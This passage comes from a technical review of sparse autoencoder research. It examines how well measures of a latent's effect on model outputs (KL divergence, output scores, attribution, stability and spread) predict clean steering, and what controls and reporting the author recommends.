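In one comparison, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which depends on the squares of the activations. An L2 penalty shrinks activations but generally does not bring them to exactly zero, so it produces a dense code. Both versions reached the target about equally well, but the L2 version had more drift, the amount by which the distance to the other two prototypes changed along the way. Across the three models, it had up to 4.9 times as much drift as the L1 version,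 and the gap was greatest at the larger of two penalty coefficients.

Less drift should mean fewer unintended changes, but drift is measured on the autoencoder's latent activations, not on the model's output. The L1 and L2 versions have different latents, and the same change in distance between activations need not correspond to the same change in what the model writes. The steered paths are better evidence. The table compares steering through the sparse autoencoder with applying the same optimisation directly to the queries.

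| Model | Target | Successful paths, sparse / direct (%) | Invalid paths, sparse / direct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Short | 55.5 / 54.0 | 21.0 / 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | Safe | 15.2 / 14.8 | 20.1 / 23.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Long | 8.4 / 7.8 | 21.6 / 24.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | 38.9 / 38.0 | 54.2 / 54.7 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Safe | 10.4 / 9.4 | 52.3 / 55.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Long | 5.2 / 4.9 | 52.2 / 55.6 |
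| Llama 3.1 8B | Short | 40.4 / 39.9 | 43.0 / 48.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe | 9.6 / 9.3 | 43.0 / 45.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Long | 5.9 / 5.0 | 42.2 / 48.8 |

Sparse steering reaches the target slightly more often than direct steering in all nine cases, but never by more than 1.5 percentage points. The test set has about 3,050 grids, so sampling error alone could produce most of these differences individually. Sparse steering also produces fewer invalid paths, meaning paths that break the rules of the task. This reduction is as large as 6.6 points, and in most cases it is too large to be due to chance.

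These results compare a sparse code with a dense one, or with none, so they don't favour any particular L0. SAEs with L0s of 20 and 200 would both count as sparse in this comparison. The latents also describe individual attention heads, and 256 or 512 latents for 96 or 128 dimensions is a much smaller expansion than in the GPT-2 experiment's residual-stream dictionaries. Testing whether lower L0 reduces side effects in this setting would require steering with SAEs of several L0s, adjusting the strengths until the target concept is equally strong in the text, and comparing how much everything else has changed.

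## What a large effect on outputs does and does not show about a latent

A latent can score well on the usual measures of SAE quality and still have no influence on what the model writes, because neither reconstruction error nor an interpretability score involves changing anything in the model. In a perturbation test, the only change is a push along the latent's direction, so that push must cause any difference in the predictions.

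The test also needs no human labels or prior interpretation of the latent, because KL compares two predictions by the same model. Wang and colleagues found that effects on the output also help with choosing latents for steering. They selected latents by the change in token confidence and compared that criterion with the output score introduced in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025).

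### Latents that detect a concept and latents that produce it

Arad and colleagues start by listing the 20 vocabulary tokens that each latent's decoder vector points towards most. They find these by applying the model's final step, which turns an activation into token scores, directly to the decoder vector. Call this list ℓ. The input score compares ℓ with the text that activates the latent. If T is the set of tokens on which the latent activates most strongly, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

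S_in = |T ∩ ℓ| / |T|

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without a large increase in the latent's activation. In each run they find the token from ℓ that the model ranks highest and calculate

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is that token's probability, r is its rank and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score S_out is P with the increase minus P without it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even a rank of 1,000 lowers P by only 0.4%. In practice, the score is close to the rise in probability of the latent's most successful token.

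Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both.

Latents with high output scores steered better. For each latent, the researchers generated 50 short texts and counted the tokens from ℓ in each. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with an output score above 0.9. An output-score threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents and raised the average by around 0.4, whereas removing the same number at random made no significant difference. The average also rose within the late layers, from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4, so favouring late layers doesn't explain the whole gain.

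Part of this gain is built in because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. AxBench is a more independent test because a judge rates the text for a concept. On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, filtering with a threshold of 0.1 raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold improvements over Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. They report a two- to threefold improvement relative to the lower scores in the original AxBench paper. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose latents missed the threshold, while the scores of competing methods cover every concept.

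One of their examples suggests why a latent that detects a concept may not make the model produce it. A latent at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and points towards the same word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When they steered with it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if it had just read "primary" and was continuing the phrase. The latent seems to represent the word the model has just read, which later layers use to predict the next one.

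Steering that makes a model repeat "school" must change its predictions a lot, so this latent would have a large KL at that strength despite its tiny output score. The steering gains from output scores are therefore evidence for selecting latents by a particular kind of effect, and only indirect evidence for selecting them by effect size.

### How a poor dictionary could have large effects

A dictionary chosen only to maximize mean KL would consist of near-copies of one direction. For small pushes, the effect of a unit direction d is proportional to dᵀGd, where G is the model's average sensitivity matrix, and this is largest along one axis. A dictionary of 20,000 latents, each with a cosine of 0.95 to that axis, would have a mean effect of at least 90% of the maximum (0.95² ≈ 0.90), but it would represent almost nothing else in the model's activations.

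Requiring good reconstruction doesn't fully solve this, because a dictionary can combine perfect reconstruction, a low L0 and very large effects without containing any of the true features. In the earlier example, the two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), G = diag(4, 1), and the true directions have a mean score of 2.5. An SAE could instead have four latents along (1, 0.1), (1, −0.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1). Scaled to length one, each scores 3.97, close to the maximum of 4. Together they can rebuild any activation in the plane exactly, with at most two active at once. To rebuild (0, 1), the SAE adds about five units of (1, 0.1) and five of (−1, 0.1), and the large first coordinates cancel. An L1 penalty would discourage such large activations, but the L0 is still only two.

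We have no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce this dictionary, but the example shows why a rise in mean KL at lower L0 isn't by itself a sign of improvement.

A large KL can also come from damage to the model. Arad and colleagues steered with a latent for "hair" and, at the best strength, got a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model wrote only "hair", over and over. The repetition is further from the model's normal predictions, so it would have a higher KL. To avoid favouring such text, they chose strengths using the number of list tokens divided by the text's perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text improbable. The GPT-2 experiment has no such correction, and its longest pushes exceed the typical distance between two unrelated activations. Comparing with a random direction accounts for the damage that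 any push of that length does, but not for the extra damage from pushing along an especially sensitive axis.

Averages over ordinary text understate the effects of latents that matter only in rare contexts. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, describes two similar latents from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Both activate on "green" and point towards green-related tokens. When the prompt asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the second did not change the answer. The second latent connects to later latents for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the prompt asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

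Suppose such a latent causes a KL of 2 on one token in a thousand and 0.001 on all the others. Its mean KL is 0.003, less than a third of the mean for a direction that causes a KL of 0.01 everywhere. Lee and Heimersheim's selection rule adds to the problem because it limited the tests of each latent to sequences where that latent was inactive.

Knowing which later latents a latent connects to helps somewhat in predicting whether it will change the model's answer. Goel and colleagues made ten groups of three to five similar latents, only one of which would change the answer to a given prompt, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 rank the latents in each group by how likely they were to be that one. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, the correct latent's average rank was 0.446 when Claude was given the activating texts and the promoted tokens, and 0.355 when it was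 also given the later latents that each candidate connects to.

### Side effects at equal effect size

Even in contexts where a latent matters, two latents with equally large effects can differ in how predictable and how contained those effects are. Duan measured both properties. He added each latent's decoder vector at the last position of a text and recorded the change in the logits, Δᵢ, for each context i. Stability is the average agreement between these changes and their mean Δ̄:

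stability = (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)|

The spread here is the number of latents in a later layer's SAE that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the average length of the logit change. A latent with twice the effect on the output can therefore change twice as many later latents and have the same spread.

Duan used properties such as decoder geometry to predict which latents would steer cleanly, then tested the predictions on new latents and new texts. He matched the "clean" and "messy" groups on predicted effect size. The table gives the main comparison for each model.

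| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Spread, clean / messy | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.682 / 0.707 | Stability |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450 | Spread |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281 | Spread |

The spreads aren't comparable between models, because each model has its own SAEs. Within Llama, the two groups changed the logits by almost the same amount on average (12.82 and 12.85), but the messy latents disturbed about a third more later latents per unit of effect. A ranking by effect size would not have shown this difference. The evidence from Pythia and Gemma is weaker because the groups in those models differed in actual effect size.

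Duan found that latents in GPT-2 small whose directions had closer neighbours in the dictionary tended to disturb a larger number of later latents, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Braun and colleagues found that neighbours become more similar as the sparsity penalty increases, so directions in sparser dictionaries might disturb more of the later latents as well as having larger effects on outputs. This is a guess, because Duan didn't vary L0.

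### Effects that change with the context

A latent can work properly and still have different effects in different prompts. One that helps the model copy a word, for example, should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for such latents in three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed one active latent at a time in up to 64 contexts, scaled each resulting logit change to length one, and compared the directions. If the changes all point roughly the same way, the latent acts as a single steering direction. Otherwise, they may lie along a few shared directions or be diffuse.

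One group of latents influenced the model's answers about which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 latents in this group with enough data, only 25 (0.2%) had a single consistent direction, while 2,032 (19%) had effects with some structure in a few dimensions. Latents in the other group were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task that depends on the prompt, such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. Of the 239 selections in this group, three had a single direction, three had effects confined to a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and the other 159 fitted none of these categories.

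These context-dependent latents still affected the model's performance. In one task, the model had to give the right label after the prompt assigned labels to sets of trigger words. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine latents of a TopK SAE together, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. None of the nine important latents had a single consistent direction.

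KL has an advantage for latents whose effects vary by context because it averages the sizes of the changes, so opposite or unrelated changes don't cancel. For the same reason, KL can't distinguish a latent that reliably copies words from one that disturbs the output arbitrarily. Stability scores can't either, since both latents would score low. Telling them apart requires knowing the right output in each context.

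The counts come from one layer of one model and depend on the thresholds for each category, which Hoang and colleagues present as practical choices. They also didn't compare SAEs of the same type at different L0.

### Finding a latent and predicting its effect

Researchers usually find a latent by looking for activations that correlate with a behaviour, and only then use it to change that behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well the first step predicts the second. They used GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as recalling capitals and adding numbers. Their measure of an intervention's effect is

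attribution = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where H is the activation at every position after the first, Δ(H) is the change the experimenter makes to it, and F is the log-probability of the task's answer, rescaled within each task. Attribution can be positive or negative, so it keeps the direction of the effect on a chosen answer, which KL discards. For steering, it grows in proportion to the length of the push. One backward pass through the model gives the gradient ∇F for a prompt.

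For comparison, Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line to each latent's score and F across prompts. If the score caused F, the slope would predict how a push changes F. But suppose two coordinates of the activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A line fitted to the first coordinate has a slope of one, yet pushing that coordinate alone does nothing. We can't detect this from prompts in which the two coordinates never differ.

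In the experiments, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the fitted slope, depending on the model. Attribution closely matched the measured effect of small pushes. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents, the gradient predicted the sign of the effect in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the fitted line. The fitted line did poorly partly because it uses only the final position. For latents that never activate there, it predicts zero, which counts as wrong.

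Attribution also helped with choosing latents. In 28 comparisons with pushes about as large as each latent's maximum activation, it ranked the latent with the largest effect first 16 times, compared with once for the slope and three times for a more elaborate statistical importance score. When the pushes were five times as large, attribution missed the measured effect by more than half its own size for most latents. The effects of long pushes like those in the GPT-2 experiment therefore need to be measured directly.

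These results strengthen the case for testing the effects of latents, because activation patterns were a poor substitute. But Guo and colleagues judged the latents they selected by the absolute size of their effect on the answer and did not check what else changed.

### Comparing an effect with the right one

A stricter test is possible when the variables in a task are known. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used GPT-2 small and sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Three variables describe each sentence: the name the model should give, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. Earlier research had identified the attention heads that GPT-2 uses for this task.

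They first built a supervised dictionary, with one direction for each value of each variable. The direction for the answer "Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences:

u(Mary) = E[a | answer = Mary] − E[a]

To change the answer from Mary to Mike, the edit adds u(Mike) and subtracts u(Mary). For comparison, the activation from a sentence in which the name really is Mike is inserted at the same place. Edit accuracy is the share of edits that lead to the same next-token prediction as this inserted activation. An edit that overshoots and makes the model predict something else counts as a failure, however large its effect.

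An SAE may represent the same information with different latents, so Makelov and colleagues didn't require it to match the supervised directions. For each edit, they searched for the latents whose removal or addition would bring the activation closest to the target, allowing two changes in total. An SAE could pass this test by having a single latent for each whole sentence pattern and replacing everything at once. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. If latent i contributes fᵢdᵢ to a reconstruction x̂ with offset c, its share is

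wᵢ = fᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − c) / ‖x̂ − c‖²

and the shares add up to one. A good edit has high accuracy and removes a small share.

SAEs with an L1 penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. Gated and especially TopK SAEs were competitive with it, at least when the researchers chose the best latents for each edit regardless of their interpretation. An SAE with decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values did much worse than a trained one, so the test can distinguish learned directions from arbitrary ones.

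The competitive SAEs had an easier job than general-purpose ones because Makelov and colleagues trained them on sentences from the task itself and gave the TopK SAEs three active latents, equal to the number of variables. L1 SAEs trained on ordinary web text did even worse than L1 SAEs trained on the task sentences. The method also requires someone to identify the right variables first, which limits it to simple tasks with fixed templates. Within such a task, though, an experimenter could vary L0 and check whether stronger directions also make more accurate edits.

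### Controls that other measures fail

The older measures aren't a safe alternative to effect size. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described a sample of latents and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them.

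In many settings, the interpretability scores and reconstruction measures were similar for the trained and random models. The gap in interpretability was narrower in the larger models than in the smallest ones. When each token got a new random vector every time it appeared, interpretability fell almost to chance. This suggests that a random network preserves enough of its input text's structure for an SAE to find latents that are easy to describe. Most of these latents respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, but the average scores don't capture this difference.

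*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar failure when the language model is trained but part of the SAE is random. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of an entity can be changed, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. So a causal test can also fail to distinguish trained SAEs from partly random controls. "Random" is somewhat too strong for one version, because each decoder vector only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, so training could still determine up to 36% of its squared length.

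Interpreting effect size also requires a control with random weights. A random network still responds when its activations are perturbed, and it may respond more in some directions than others. If the directions of sparser SAEs also had larger effects in a GPT-2 with random weights, the relation between sparsity and effect size would not be evidence about anything GPT-2 had learned. Lee and Heimersheim didn't include this comparison.

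### What a report of effect size should include

Researchers should report KL over a range of perturbation lengths and mark each dictionary's typical activation on the curve. Without that mark, readers can't tell whether a given length is ordinary or extreme for the latents in each dictionary. Researchers should also state which positions they perturbed, because perturbing every position is a different intervention from perturbing only the last one.

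The baselines should include a cov-random mixture at the same lengths, as well as contrastive directions for known concepts to show how large a meaningful effect can be. An experimenter can also add random directions with the same second-moment matrix M as the dictionary, to test whether individual latents matter beyond the dictionary's overall spread. For claims about learned features, the baselines should also include the random-weights control.

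The mean effect should be reported with the median and, for instance, the 10th and 90th percentiles across latents. If the mean doubles while the median stays the same, a few latents probably account for the change. Readers also need to know how many latents are alive, how the researchers chose the ones they tested, and whether the result holds for SAEs from several training runs. Reporting effects separately for contexts where a latent is active and inactive would keep the average from hiding a rare but important effect.

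Specificity is the hardest part to standardise because it depends on the intended effect. When a latent has a clear target, such as a particular answer, researchers can report how much the target changes at a fixed KL. Otherwise, they can count how many latents change in a later layer's SAE at that KL, provided they use the same later SAE for every dictionary they compare. For SAEs of different L0, they would adjust each push until the KL is equal and then compare the side effects. If the sparser dictionary disturbed more later latents at equal KL, its stronger directions would also be less selective.
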